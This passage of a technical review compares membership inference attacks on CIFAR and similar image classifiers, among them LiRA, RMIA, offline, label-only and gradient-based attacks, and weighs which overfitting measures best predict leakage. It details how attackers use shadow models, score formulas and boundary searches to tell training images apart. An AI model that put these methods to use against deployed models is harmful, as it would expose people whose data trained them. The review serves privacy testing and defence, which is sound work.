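| … with 10 times the weight decay | 92.2% | 1.39% |
| … with 20 times the weight decay | 89.3% | 0.54% |
| … with 100 times the weight decay | 18.9% | 0.10% |
| Best combination of measures | 93.2% | 1.21% |

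Each increase in dropout reduced leakage but also lowered accuracy. The best combination used moderate amounts of several measures and cut the TPR to a fifth while lowering accuracy by about half a percentage point. With 100 times the weight decay, the attack did no better than guessing because the network had learned almost nothing. A low ROC curve is therefore a good result only if the classifier is also accurate.

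Less protection against overfitting doesn't always mean more leakage. Cutting weight decay to a tenth of the usual amount lowered the attack's TPR from 5.93% to 4.77%, and test accuracy also fell.

### Where the two studies disagree

Proper training seems to reduce LiRA's success by less than Rahmani and colleagues suggest. They note that LiRA's published TPR of 8.4% on CIFAR-10 can be reduced to 0.18% "with proper training". When they tested a ResNet-18 with cropping, mirroring and Cutout, they found a TPR of 0.54%. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues used the same combination for their standard CIFAR-10 version and found a TPR of 10.27%, 19 times as high, on classifiers with a smaller accuracy gap.

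The most likely explanation for the difference is how closely the networks fitted their training images. Training accuracy was 99.9% for Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues but 95.4% for Rahmani and colleagues, whose checkpoints show leakage rising steeply as training accuracy approaches 100%. Rahmani and colleagues' best network was also less accurate on test images (89.2%) than the network Carlini and colleagues attacked (92%) and its stronger version (94.1%). The stronger version still had a TPR of 2.72%. A weaker or poorly matched attack could also explain part of the difference.

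Good evidence supports the direction of the effect, but 0.18% is not a safe estimate of what augmentation alone achieves on an accurate classifier. The 2.72% figure is probably more realistic for a network trained from scratch on half of CIFAR-10.

### What else changes along with overfitting

Each of these experiments changes something besides overfitting. Augmentation, for example, also gives the attacker new queries to try. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) compared a simple loss attack with one that combines the losses on several altered copies of each image. On a ResNet with 110 layers, training on ten altered copies of each CIFAR-10 image raised test accuracy from 84.9% to 92.7%. The simple attack's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 58.8%, but the combined attack's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 67.1%. On a Wide ResNet, the combined attack's accuracy rose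 from 62.9% to 70.1%.

A developer who tested only the simple attack would have concluded that augmentation made these networks safer. The study measured average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the left end of the ROC curve also rose. When Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues used LiRA, they submitted only shifted and mirrored copies of images, but their stronger form of augmentation also trained networks on rotated, recoloured and mixed images. It is unclear whether an attacker could gain from submitting copies altered in those ways too.

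Chen and colleagues changed the labels instead of the training method. CIFAR-100's classes also form 20 broader groups, so the same images can be used to train a classifier with either 100 classes or 20. The table gives results for LiRA and its main competitor, RMIA, each with only five shadow models.

| ResNet-18 from Chen and colleagues | Accuracy gap (points) | LiRA: balanced accuracy | LiRA: TPR at 0.1% FPR | RMIA: balanced accuracy | RMIA: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
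|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 broad classes | 25.4 | 67.6% | 0.46% | 66.2% | 2.12% |
| 100 classes | 37.6 | 74.2% | 2.50% | 75.3% | 9.44% |
| 100 classes, 10% of training labels wrong | 50.5 | 78.9% | 3.26% | 80.8% | 7.22% |

Reducing the number of classes from 100 to 20 lowered balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 points and cut the TPR to about a fifth of its previous value. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the shorter list of probabilities, which gives an attacker less information. But LiRA and RMIA use only the confidence in the correct class, so reduced overfitting seems a better explanation for these two attacks.

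Wrong labels widened the gap further and raised the average success of both attacks, but LiRA's TPR rose only a little and RMIA's fell. This comparison is harder to interpret because only training images had wrong labels, so members and non-members no longer came from quite the same source.

Transfer learning changes the most factors at once. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues used pretrained classifiers with a different network design, far more training data and a much shorter training run. To separate some of these effects, they also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, the design they had used for the other CIFAR-10 versions. Its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 0.78%, compared with 2.72% for the stronger version trained from scratch and 0.52% for EfficientNet-V2. Most of the improvement therefore came without changing the network design, though dropout, weight decay and the length of training still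 differed.

Pretraining weakens some attacks more than others. Chen and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with a pretrained one. On CIFAR-100, pretraining reduced LiRA's balanced accuracy from 74.5% to 59.9%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 0.96% to 0.24%, but balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 57.6% to 58.1%, so a developer who checked only balanced accuracy would have missed the improvement.

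How well transfer learning protects people also depends on how many examples the developer has. In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained networks on different numbers of images per class. Most attacks became less successful as that number grew, roughly following a power law, so each doubling of the examples weakened the attack by about the same factor. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues had about 2,500 training images per class for CIFAR-10 and 250 for CIFAR-100. The TPR against their pretrained classifiers was 0.52% for CIFAR-10 and 2.37% for CIFAR-100, which fits this pattern, although CIFAR-100 is also a harder task. A hospital that fine-tunes a pretrained network on a few dozen scans per disease should expect more leakage than in either case.

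## Which measure of overfitting best predicts how much a classifier leaks?

Measures of overfitting based on loss predict leakage best when researchers keep the images and the network design fixed. Across different datasets, no measure is accurate enough to replace an actual attack.

### The accuracy gap against test accuracy

Carlini and colleagues trained a range of CIFAR-10 networks and compared each one's accuracy gap with LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Networks with larger gaps generally leaked more. But the attack found 100 times as many members for some networks as for others with the same gap. There was a clear trend for networks with higher test accuracy to leak more.

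They also found that a larger accuracy gap did not always mean more leakage across datasets. Their networks for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 all reached 100% training accuracy, with test accuracies of 90%, 65% and 60%. The attack's AUC rose with the accuracy gap, but at low FPRs the CIFAR-10 networks were easier to attack than the ImageNet ones, even though their gap was 10 points and ImageNet's was 35. The attack on ImageNet used only 64 shadow models instead of 256, but in their CIFAR-10 tests, using more than 64 brought diminishing returns.

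Rahmani and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the gap between training and test accuracy predicts leakage better than test accuracy does. They attacked more than 1,000 networks that had the same design and the same training and test images but were trained in different ways. The attack's true-positive rate rose clearly with the gap. It varied up to tenfold among networks with the same gap, and up to 100-fold among networks with the same test accuracy.

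Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023), who ran their own experiments for the survey *SoK*, also concluded that attack success depends on the generalization gap and not directly on the model's accuracy. However, they measured only average attack accuracy, so their results don't cover attack success at low false-positive rates.

Like the other main study, the one by Rahmani and colleagues found that among networks with the same gap between training and test accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to leak more. At a fixed gap, higher test accuracy means higher training accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy has the same gap as one with 80% and 70%, but the second misclassifies a fifth of its training images and has probably memorised far fewer of them.

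Two of the networks described earlier had almost equal gaps but leaked very different amounts. The gap was 17.7 points for an early checkpoint with 86% training accuracy and 17.5 points for a fully trained network with 98.9%. LiRA's TPR was 0.16% on the early checkpoint and 4.61% on the fully trained network, though poorly matched shadow models may exaggerate this 29-fold difference.

### Why the studies disagree

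Rahmani and colleagues suspect that Carlini and colleagues trained their networks on different sets of images, some easier to attack than others. Results from Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues make this unlikely to explain a 100-fold difference. Each of their 256 standard CIFAR-10 classifiers was trained on a different random half of the images, yet the standard deviation of the TPR was only about 5% of its average. Even for their pretrained classifiers, which leaked much less, the standard deviation was only a quarter of the average.

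A better explanation is that the two studies varied different things. Carlini and colleagues used three sizes of a plain convolutional network, three sizes of Wide ResNet, three training algorithms and four levels of augmentation. Larger networks leaked more within each family, while the training algorithm made little difference. Larger networks are also usually more accurate, so size differences could produce a link between accuracy and leakage. Augmentation has the opposite effect, since it usually raises accuracy but reduced leakage in their tests.

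Accuracy and leakage can also rise together when the network design stays the same. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained 22 configurations of a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. In their published figures, the rank correlation between test accuracy and TPR is 0.82, where 1 would mean that the configurations fall in the same order on both measures and 0 would mean no relationship.

Test accuracy can rise or fall as leakage increases, probably depending on how accurate the least protected network is. Rahmani and colleagues' least protected network had a test accuracy of only 76.6%, so augmentation could make it both more accurate and less leaky. The least protected network in the set of 22 was already 93% accurate, and most further measures against overfitting lowered both accuracy and leakage. Test accuracy is also an imprecise predictor of leakage. Seven of the 22 configurations had test accuracies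 between 93.0% and 93.8%, but their TPRs ranged from 1.2% to 8.5%.

It is also unclear whether Rahmani and colleagues measured a gap in accuracy or in confidence. Their formula for the accuracy gap averages the network's output for the correct class. If that output is a probability, the formula gives a gap in confidence, which would capture some of the information that accuracy leaves out.

### What loss adds

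Loss is more closely related to what LiRA measures than accuracy is. LiRA compares logits, and when a classifier is confident, the logit almost equals the negative logarithm of the loss. Suppose an image has a loss of 0.001 if the network trained on it and 0.05 if it didn't. The corresponding logits are 6.91 and 2.97. They differ by 3.94, which is close to 3.91, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the losses (50). This image adds nothing to the accuracy gap, because the network classifies it correctly either way.

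This helps explain how Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 classifiers, which had a loss ratio of 71, could leak so much despite an accuracy gap of only 6.3 points. Across 41 configurations, covering several datasets and network designs, the logarithm of the loss ratio had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 and a rank correlation of 0.78 with LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues suggest that developers could use the ratio to monitor privacy risk without running an attack.

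These correlations are strong, but a Pearson correlation of 0.77 means that a straight line based on the logarithm of the ratio accounts for only about 59% of the variation in TPR. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues describe the relationship as monotonic, but if a higher ratio always went with more leakage, the rank correlation would be 1.

The ratio does better when the dataset and network design stay the same. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from the figures for the 22 Wide ResNet configurations. Those figures don't include training accuracy, so the table omits the accuracy gap.

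| Measure | Rank correlation with TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Loss ratio | 0.96 |
| Loss gap | 0.93 |
| Test accuracy | 0.82 |

Rahmani and colleagues also found that leakage followed the loss gap more smoothly than it followed the accuracy gap, although the TPR still varied by up to tenfold among networks with the same loss gap. They nevertheless recommend the accuracy gap for comparing different models, because developers may train with different loss functions, which can have very different scales.

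Very high loss ratios are poor predictors of how much more a network leaks. Among the 22 configurations, raising the ratio from 26 to 714 increased the TPR only from 5.9% to 8.5%. The higher ratio is also imprecise because it comes from a training loss rounded to 0.0004, and the unrounded loss could put it between about 630 and 820.

A very low ratio isn't always a good sign. The configuration with the most weight decay had a ratio of 1.00 only because it had learned almost nothing, so Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues advise checking test loss and accuracy alongside the ratio.

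### Where the loss ratio fails

The ratio is less reliable for comparing datasets. The table lists Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues' main image classifiers from most to least leakage.

| Classifiers | Accuracy gap (points) | Loss gap | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, standard | 27.5 | 1.097 | 10.16 | 15.79% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 6.3 | 0.224 | 71.0 | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-100, stronger | 11.5 | 0.403 | 1.50 | 3.10% |
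| CIFAR-10, stronger | 4.7 | 0.118 | 1.88 | 2.72% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 9.2 | 0.284 | 1.84 | 2.37% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 1.7 | 0.044 | 1.36 | 0.52% |
| Traffic signs, standard | 0.6 | 0.017 | 1.37 | 0.27% |
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 0.4 | 0.003 | 1.01 | 0.11% |

The standard CIFAR-10 classifiers have seven times the loss ratio of the standard CIFAR-100 ones, but their TPR is about a third lower. The standard traffic-sign classifiers and the stronger CIFAR-100 ones have similar loss ratios, 1.37 and 1.50, but their TPRs differ by a factor of 11.

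All three measures of overfitting have the same rank correlation with TPR here, about 0.88, but they misrank different classifiers. The two gaps make the standard CIFAR-10 classifiers look safer than they are, because three sets of CIFAR-100 classifiers have larger gaps. The loss ratio ranks the standard CIFAR-10 classifiers as the leakiest. Within each dataset, both gaps rank the classifiers correctly, while the loss ratio swaps the stronger and pretrained CIFAR-100 versions. Eight sets of classifiers are too few to establish which measure is best.

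One likely reason the ratio is misleading is that it divides one average by another. The standard CIFAR-10 classifiers get about 94% of test images right, so a few confident mistakes may account for much of their average test loss of 0.227. The typical non-member could have a loss much lower than this average, which would make it harder to tell from a member than the ratio suggests. On CIFAR-100, the standard classifiers get 31% of test images wrong, so high losses are much more common.

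The ratio also doesn't reflect how much an image's score varies from one model to another. Suppose a network with two classes typically gives an image a logit of 8 if it trained on the image and 4 if it didn't. The losses are about 0.0003 and 0.018, a ratio of 54. If the developer halves all the raw scores before the softmax step, the logits become 4 and 2, and the ratio falls to 7. But the random variation in the logits halves too, so an attacker who makes the same change to the shadow models will find exactly as many members as before.

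### Comparing whole distributions

He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Membership-Doctor*, propose comparing the full range of outputs for members and non-members instead of their averages. One of their measures uses entropy, which is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads the probability out. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

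Unlike loss, entropy doesn't depend on which class is correct. He and colleagues draw one histogram of entropy for members and another for non-members, then calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between them. If P and Q are the two histograms and M is their average, this is:

distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over all the bars. The distance is zero if the histograms are identical and largest if they don't overlap. The same distance is also calculated for the loss.

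They trained four network designs on six image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without augmentation and with only 10,000 training images each. For one design on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap levelled off at about 30 points after epoch 40, but the attacks kept improving and the distances between the histograms kept growing until both levelled off at about epoch 60.

The table shows how closely each measure followed attack accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four designs. Both attacks apply a neural network to the target's probabilities. The second also uses whether the target's prediction is correct.

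| Correlation with attack accuracy | Probabilities only | Probabilities and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between entropy histograms | 0.991 | 0.936 |
| Distance between loss histograms | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.756 | 0.879 |

For the first attack, a single line fitted all the datasets and designs with a correlation of 0.996:

attack accuracy = 0.416 + 0.716 × entropy distance

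For a network with a distance of 0.492, the formula predicts an accuracy of 76.8%, and the actual accuracy was 76.0%. But for a distance of zero, it predicts 41.6%, which is worse than guessing. The formula therefore can't be right for classifiers that leak very little, which are the ones a careful developer is most likely to have.

The high correlations also aren't very surprising, because an attack that relies on the target's probabilities succeeds when members and non-members get different probabilities, and the distance measures that difference. The distance is closer to a simplified attack than to an independent cause of leakage. Like average attack accuracy, it describes the whole group, so it could be small even if LiRA can identify a few members with near certainty. He et al. didn't test that, because they used accuracy as their main measure of attack success.

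Loss can also be misleading when a network is trained with label smoothing, which teaches it to be less than fully confident in the correct class. He and colleagues set the target at 20% for the correct class and divided the other 80% equally among the rest. A network that met this target would have a training loss of about 1.6 instead of almost zero, which should greatly reduce the loss ratio. Yet on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the best attack rose from 97.6% to 98.8%. He and colleagues attribute the rise to the wrong classes, whose probabilities are more even for members than for non-members, a difference that a measure based only on the correct class doesn't capture.

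### Calibration and uncertainty

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so predictions it gives a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues cite a theoretical study of likelihood ratio attacks by Zhu and colleagues (2025), which concluded that the attacker's advantage grows as calibration gets worse and shrinks as uncertainty in the data or the model increases. Data uncertainty can come from ambiguous images, for example, and model uncertainty from having too few training images to settle on one answer.

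This fits the experiments with loss. A network that is almost certain about every training image, but wrong about some new ones, is both poorly calibrated and likely to have a high loss ratio. But better calibration doesn't guarantee less leakage. Halving the raw scores, as in the earlier example, could correct an overconfident network's calibration without making the attack any harder. Training methods that prevent overconfidence are more likely to reduce leakage than correcting the probabilities after training.

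### Training images per class

The number of training images per class isn't a measure of overfitting, but a developer knows it before training starts. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, found that it predicts leakage from fine-tuned classifiers through a power law:

log(TPR − FPR) = −β_S log(S) − β₀

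Here S is the number of training images per class, and β_S and β₀ are constants. The attacker's advantage at a fixed FPR is the TPR minus the FPR.

They derived the law from a simplified classifier that represents each image as a list of numbers. For each class, it stores the average of the S training images, and it scores a new image by its similarity to that average. The argument has three steps:

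1. Adding an image to the training set moves the class average towards it by an amount proportional to 1/S, so the image's score rises by a similar proportion.
2. The score also varies because the other training images are random. This variation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√S.
3. The attacker's signal is the rise in the score divided by the random variation, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√S. When the signal is weak, the advantage shrinks at the same rate.

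In this model β_S is therefore ½, so four times as many images per class would halve the advantage. Suppose LiRA has a TPR of 2.1% at an FPR of 0.1% with 100 images per class, an advantage of 2 percentage points. At the same FPR, the TPR would fall to 1.1% with 400 images per class and 0.3% with 10,000.

Tobaben and colleagues then tested the law on real images. They mainly took a pretrained network and trained only a new final layer, using datasets of many sizes. They report that the law fitted these results very well and also predicted results well for a different pretrained network and for other ways of fine-tuning. The risk to the most exposed image fell more slowly than the average risk.

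The law may not apply to networks trained from scratch. It holds only if the attacker's signal shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, and Tobaben and colleagues warn that this might not happen in larger networks of that kind. Carlini and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution, because their ImageNet networks leaked less at low FPRs than their CIFAR-10 networks, despite having fewer training images per class (about 500, against 2,500).

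Even for fine-tuned networks, the number of images per class isn't enough to predict how leakage differs between datasets. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues' pretrained CIFAR-10 classifiers had ten times as many training images per class as their CIFAR-100 ones. With β_S at ½, the formula predicts an advantage 3.2 times smaller for CIFAR-10, but it was 5.4 times smaller. Their pretrained traffic-sign classifiers leaked even less than the CIFAR-10 ones, despite having far fewer images per class (about 600). Traffic signs are much easier to classify, and the formula accounts for this only through β₀, which a developer can't know without running attacks on similar classifiers.

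## How do the curves change with what the attacker knows and can afford?

Most of the results so far assume an attacker who sees the full list of probabilities and trains a few hundred shadow models in the same way as the target, including the image in question in half of their training sets. Attackers who lack some of these advantages usually find fewer members, and the effect is often much larger at the left end of the ROC curve than in the AUC. Some of these disadvantages also matter more when the classifier is less overfitted.

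### Training the shadow models in advance

Standard LiRA is an online attack, which means the attacker first learns which image to test and then trains shadow models on it. Each new batch of images requires new models. Offline LiRA uses only "out" models, which the attacker can train beforehand on other images.

Without "in" scores, the attacker can't calculate a likelihood ratio. The offline attack instead measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member:

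offline score = 1 − Pr(Z > s)

Here s is the target's logit for the image, and Z is a random draw from the image's "out" bell curve. The test is one-sided because only unusually high confidence counts as evidence of membership. The easy outlier described earlier had a logit of 6.91, with an "out" mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A non-member would score that high only 0.5% of the time, so the offline score is 99.5%. For the easy inlier, with an "out" mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the offline score is only 66%.

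The offline attack's weakness appears when an easy inlier scores high by chance. If it scored 9, the offline attack would rank it almost level with the outlier, because a non-member would score that high only 0.6% of the time. The online attack also uses the "in" curve, which has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. With both curves, the inlier's score is only 3 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, compared with 44 times for the outlier's score.

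Carlini and colleagues found that training the shadow models in advance lowered the attack's TPR only a little. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline attack's TPR was at most 20% below the online attack's when both used the same number of shadow models. Jebreel and Sánchez found a much larger difference, especially on some of the less overfitted classifiers.

| Classifiers | Online: TPR at 0.1% FPR | Offline: TPR at 0.1% FPR | Online: AUC | Offline: AUC |
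|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 10.27% | 3.26% | 76.5% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger | 2.72% | 0.54% | 65.8% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.52% | 0.10% | 56.6% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 15.79% | 6.04% | 88.3% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-100, stronger | 3.10% | 1.14% | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 2.37% | 0.29% | 67.8% | 52.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the offline attack found about a third as many members as the online attack on the standard classifiers and a fifth as many on the other two. It did no better than guessing against the pretrained version. One likely reason is that training on an image changes its score less when the classifier overfits less, so more images behave like the easy inlier.

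The AUC understates how well the offline attack finds members at low FPRs on the standard CIFAR-10 classifiers. An attack with one shared threshold had a higher AUC (60.0% against 55.6%), but the offline attack found over 30 times as many members at an FPR of 0.1%. The offline attack's ROC curve is higher than the other attack's on the left and lower on the right.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published LiRA code and also got much weaker offline results than Carlini and colleagues had reported. They note that two other teams did too. The original finding was therefore probably too optimistic, even for overfitted classifiers.

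### How many shadow models are enough?

Carlini and colleagues needed about six minutes to train a CIFAR classifier, so training 256 of them one after another would take roughly 26 hours. On CIFAR-10, using more than 64 shadow models improved the online attack only a little, but its performance dropped quickly with fewer.

The main difficulty is estimating the standard deviations. With four shadow models, each bell curve depends on just two scores. If an image's two "out" scores happen to be 3.0 and 3.2, the estimated standard deviation is 0.14, and a target score of 4 appears to be more than six standard deviations above the mean. If the true standard deviation is 1.5, that score is unremarkable. Errors like this produce very confident false positives, which lower the ROC curve most at its left end.

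An attacker with few models can estimate a separate pair of means for each image but use the same two standard deviations for all images. Carlini and colleagues found that this worked better with fewer than 64 models and slightly worse with more.

That cut-off seems to depend on overfitting. Jebreel and Sánchez had 255 shadow models for each target. On their standard CIFAR-10 classifiers, separate standard deviations gave a higher TPR than shared ones at an FPR of 0.1% (10.27% against 9.14%). But shared ones did better on the stronger version (3.48% against 2.72%) and the pretrained version (0.83% against 0.52%). On the pretrained traffic-sign classifiers, sharing raised the TPR from 0.11%, about the same as guessing, to 0.23%. Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that estimates for individual images become unreliable when a model generalises well. On CIFAR-100, however, separate standard deviations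 did better on all three versions. A developer testing a classifier can try both with the same shadow models.

Submitting altered copies of the image takes much less computation than training more models. The 18 shifted and mirrored copies described earlier help even more at an FPR of 0.001%, raising LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 from 1.0% to 2.2%. The copies need to resemble those the network trained on. Carlini and colleagues also tested an older attack that submits copies with random noise added, and even 100 noisy copies brought no improvement at low FPRs.

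### RMIA and the attacker with one shadow model

RMIA, LiRA's main competitor, needs fewer shadow models because it estimates only one number for each image, the shadow models' average confidence. The full version has an extra setting, γ, which determines how clearly the image under test, x, must beat a random image z:

ratio(x, z) = (p(x) / q(x)) ÷ (p(z) / q(z))

Here p is the target's confidence and q is the shadow models' average confidence. The ratio estimates how much more likely training is to produce this target if the training set includes x than if it includes z. The score of x is the share of random images z for which the ratio is at least γ. The simplest form of RMIA, described earlier, sets γ to 1.

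In the earlier example, the target's confidence in x was 1.5 times the shadow models' average. If the target's confidence in z is 90% and the shadow models' average is 75%, the ratio for z is 1.2, so the pairwise ratio is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. x wins if γ is 1 but not if γ is 2. In an offline attack, none of the shadow models trained on x, which makes their average confidence too low, so the attacker scales it up.

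Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that 2,500 random images worked almost as well as 25,000. The table shows their comparison of RMIA and LiRA on CIFAR-100, measured by TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. LiRA is online in every row except the first, because the online version needs at least two models. RMIA is online only in the last row.

| Shadow models | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: TPR | RMIA: AUC | RMIA: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
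| 1 | 69.0% | 0.54% | 87.2% | 2.06% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 1.15% | 88.9% | 4.90% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 3.64% | 89.8% | 7.05% |
| 254 | 91.5% | 10.85% | 91.0% | 11.35% |

With one shadow model, RMIA's AUC is 18 points higher than LiRA's, but much of that difference comes from the weakness of offline LiRA. With two models, RMIA's AUC is only 4 points higher than online LiRA's, though RMIA still finds four times as many members at the low FPR. With 254 models, the two attacks perform about equally, and LiRA did better in the later tests described above.

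Using more shadow models raises the left end of RMIA's curve far more than its AUC. In the offline attack, going from one model to 127 increased the AUC only from 87.2% to 90.6%, but raised the TPR at the left end from 2.06% to 11.45%. A developer who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the extra models helped little.

RMIA's advantage with few models doesn't seem to depend on very heavy overfitting. On CIFAR-10, where all the attacks were less successful, its AUC with one model was 68.6%, compared with 53.2% for LiRA. In Chen and colleagues' tests with five shadow models, RMIA found about four times as many members as LiRA, both on a network with an accuracy gap of 38 points and on one with a gap of 25. However, neither network was well protected against overfitting.

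### When the shadow models don't match the target

In most experiments, the shadow models train on some of the same images as the target, which a real attacker may not have. Carlini and colleagues used CINIC-10, which adds 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object to CIFAR-10, to test whether this overlap matters. They used 128 "out" models to attack a target trained on 50,000 images. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models shared no training images with the target.

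When the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models trained on the ImageNet pictures, the TPR at low FPRs fell but the AUC rose considerably. Carlini and colleagues don't explain why. Some of the non-members may also have come from the other source. A classifier tends to be less confident about unfamiliar kinds of picture, and that alone makes non-members easier to rule out. In a separate test, Zarifzadeh and colleagues deliberately took non-members from CINIC-10. The classifier's lower confidence on these images gave a simple loss attack a high AUC, but the attack still found few members at low FPRs, and offline LiRA did little better than guessing.

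The attacker's choice of network design matters less. Carlini and colleagues attacked several designs, with 64 shadow models each time. The attack worked best when the shadow models had the same design as the target, but a similar design worked almost as well, and using the wrong training algorithm made little difference. They also attacked public networks another developer had trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For a ResNet-34, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was about 5% with shadow models of the same design and 4% with a smaller or larger ResNet. Training on the full dataset therefore doesn't eliminate the leakage seen in experiments that train on half of it.

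Guessing the augmentation correctly made the biggest difference of the choices they tested. Rahmani and colleagues found the same for a network trained with CIFAR-Policy, the automatically chosen set of alterations. Training the shadow models with CIFAR-Policy too made the attack up to five times as successful. But for the network trained with all four techniques together, which had an accuracy gap of only 5.8 points, matching the augmentation made the attack less successful.

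Rahmani and colleagues suggest that so much randomness makes it hard to reproduce the target's training inputs, and that augmentation hides how difficult each image is. Their conclusion that an attacker can't benefit from knowing about complex training techniques is too broad to draw from one comparison, especially as the attack found few members on that network. With enough shadow models, matching the target's training should give more accurate "in" and "out" curves. An attacker who knows the augmentation can also choose not to use it. A developer should therefore try both kinds of shadow model and use the result of the more successful attack.

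### When the classifier returns only a label

A developer can hide the probabilities and return only the predicted class. The correctness attack still works, but it gives only one point on the ROC curve besides the two corners, at an FPR equal to the test accuracy. Other label-only attacks get a more detailed score by altering the image and seeing when the label changes. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes these attacks as indirect ways to detect a model's overconfidence about its training images.

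One such attack submits augmented copies of the image and counts how many the target classifies correctly. Another, the boundary attack, measures how far the image is from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, carry it out like this:

1. Submit the image and note the predicted class.
2. Find an altered version that the target puts in a different class.
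3. Move the altered version along the boundary, using only the labels the target returns, to bring it as close as possible to the original.
4. Answer "member" if the remaining distance is above a threshold.

Members tend to be further from the decision boundary because training has made the network more confident about them. Li and Zhang trained six networks on each of four image collections, using training sets of different sizes. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the average distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. The correctness attack had an AUC of 81.5% on that network, which implies an accuracy gap of 63 points. Networks with larger training sets overfitted less, and smaller changes to an image were enough to alter their predictions.

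They allowed up to 15,000 queries for each image, but the AUC levelled off after about 2,500. With only 131 queries, the AUC was already 82% on the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network and 93% on the CIFAR-100 one. Limiting the number of queries would therefore be a weak defence for networks like these.

Their transfer attack doesn't query the target on the image under test. The attacker collects similar images, labels them with the target's predictions and trains a shadow model on them. The attacker then applies the LOSS attack to the shadow model. This works because the shadow model reproduces some of the target's different behaviour on members, even though it never trained on them. The attack reached an AUC of 94% on the same CIFAR-10 network.

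These AUCs are a poor guide to performance at low FPRs, and Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks can work there. They are probably weak. The boundary attack has the same problem as the LOSS attack because it uses one threshold for all images, and an easy image may be far from the boundary whether or not the network trained on it. Counting augmented copies is even less precise. If the target correctly classifies all 18 copies for half of the non-members, a threshold on the count can't give an FPR below 50% unless the attacker calls nothing a member. An attacker could compare each image's distance on the target with its distances on shadow models, but would have to repeat the search on every model.

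### What access to the weights adds

*Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested one attack, IMIA, at all three levels of access. IMIA counts the steps needed to change an image's predicted class, instead of measuring the distance, and members generally take more steps. When the attacker sees only labels, IMIA uses the same kind of boundary search as Li and Zhang. When the attacker also sees probabilities, it tries small random changes and keeps those that lower the confidence in the correct class. When the attacker has the weights, it uses gradients to find the most effective changes.

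The table gives the AUC averaged over four network designs. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes, with only 5,000 training images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMIA, labels only | 71.0% | 72.1% | 70.4% |
| IMIA, probabilities | 72.4% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| IMIA, weights | 73.0% | 77.6% | 68.9% |
| LOSS attack | 70.4% | 75.2% | 68.5% |

Greater access helped a little on the CIFAR images and not at all on STL-10, though the search method changed as well as the access. IMIA was only slightly better than the LOSS attack, which needs a single query.

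Most of the benefit from the weights on CIFAR-100 came from one network, a ResNet on which IMIA's AUC rose from 89% to 96%. The average gain on the other three networks was about 1.4 points. Xue and colleagues don't report their networks' training and test accuracy, but the LOSS attack was right 86% of the time on that ResNet, which suggests severe overfitting. They compared IMIA only with attacks that use no shadow models, plotted ROC curves on linear axes, and gave no TPRs at low FPRs. Their results therefore don't show whether counting steps helps an attacker identify any members with confidence.

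*LeakBoost*, from February 2026, does report results at low FPRs. Its attack starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels until the noise image produces activations (outputs of the network's inner layers) similar to those of the image under test. It then applies GLiR, an existing attack by Leemann and colleagues, to the adjusted image. GLiR is a likelihood ratio test on gradients and needs no shadow models. The TPRs below are at an FPR of 0.1%.

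| Network | Training accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | GLiR: AUC | GLiR: TPR | LeakBoost: AUC | LeakBoost: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-4 | 72.1% | 4.6 | 53.4% | 0.06% | 81.1% | 2.39% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 94.0% | 14.0 | 57.8% | 0.11% | 88.5% | 3.05% |
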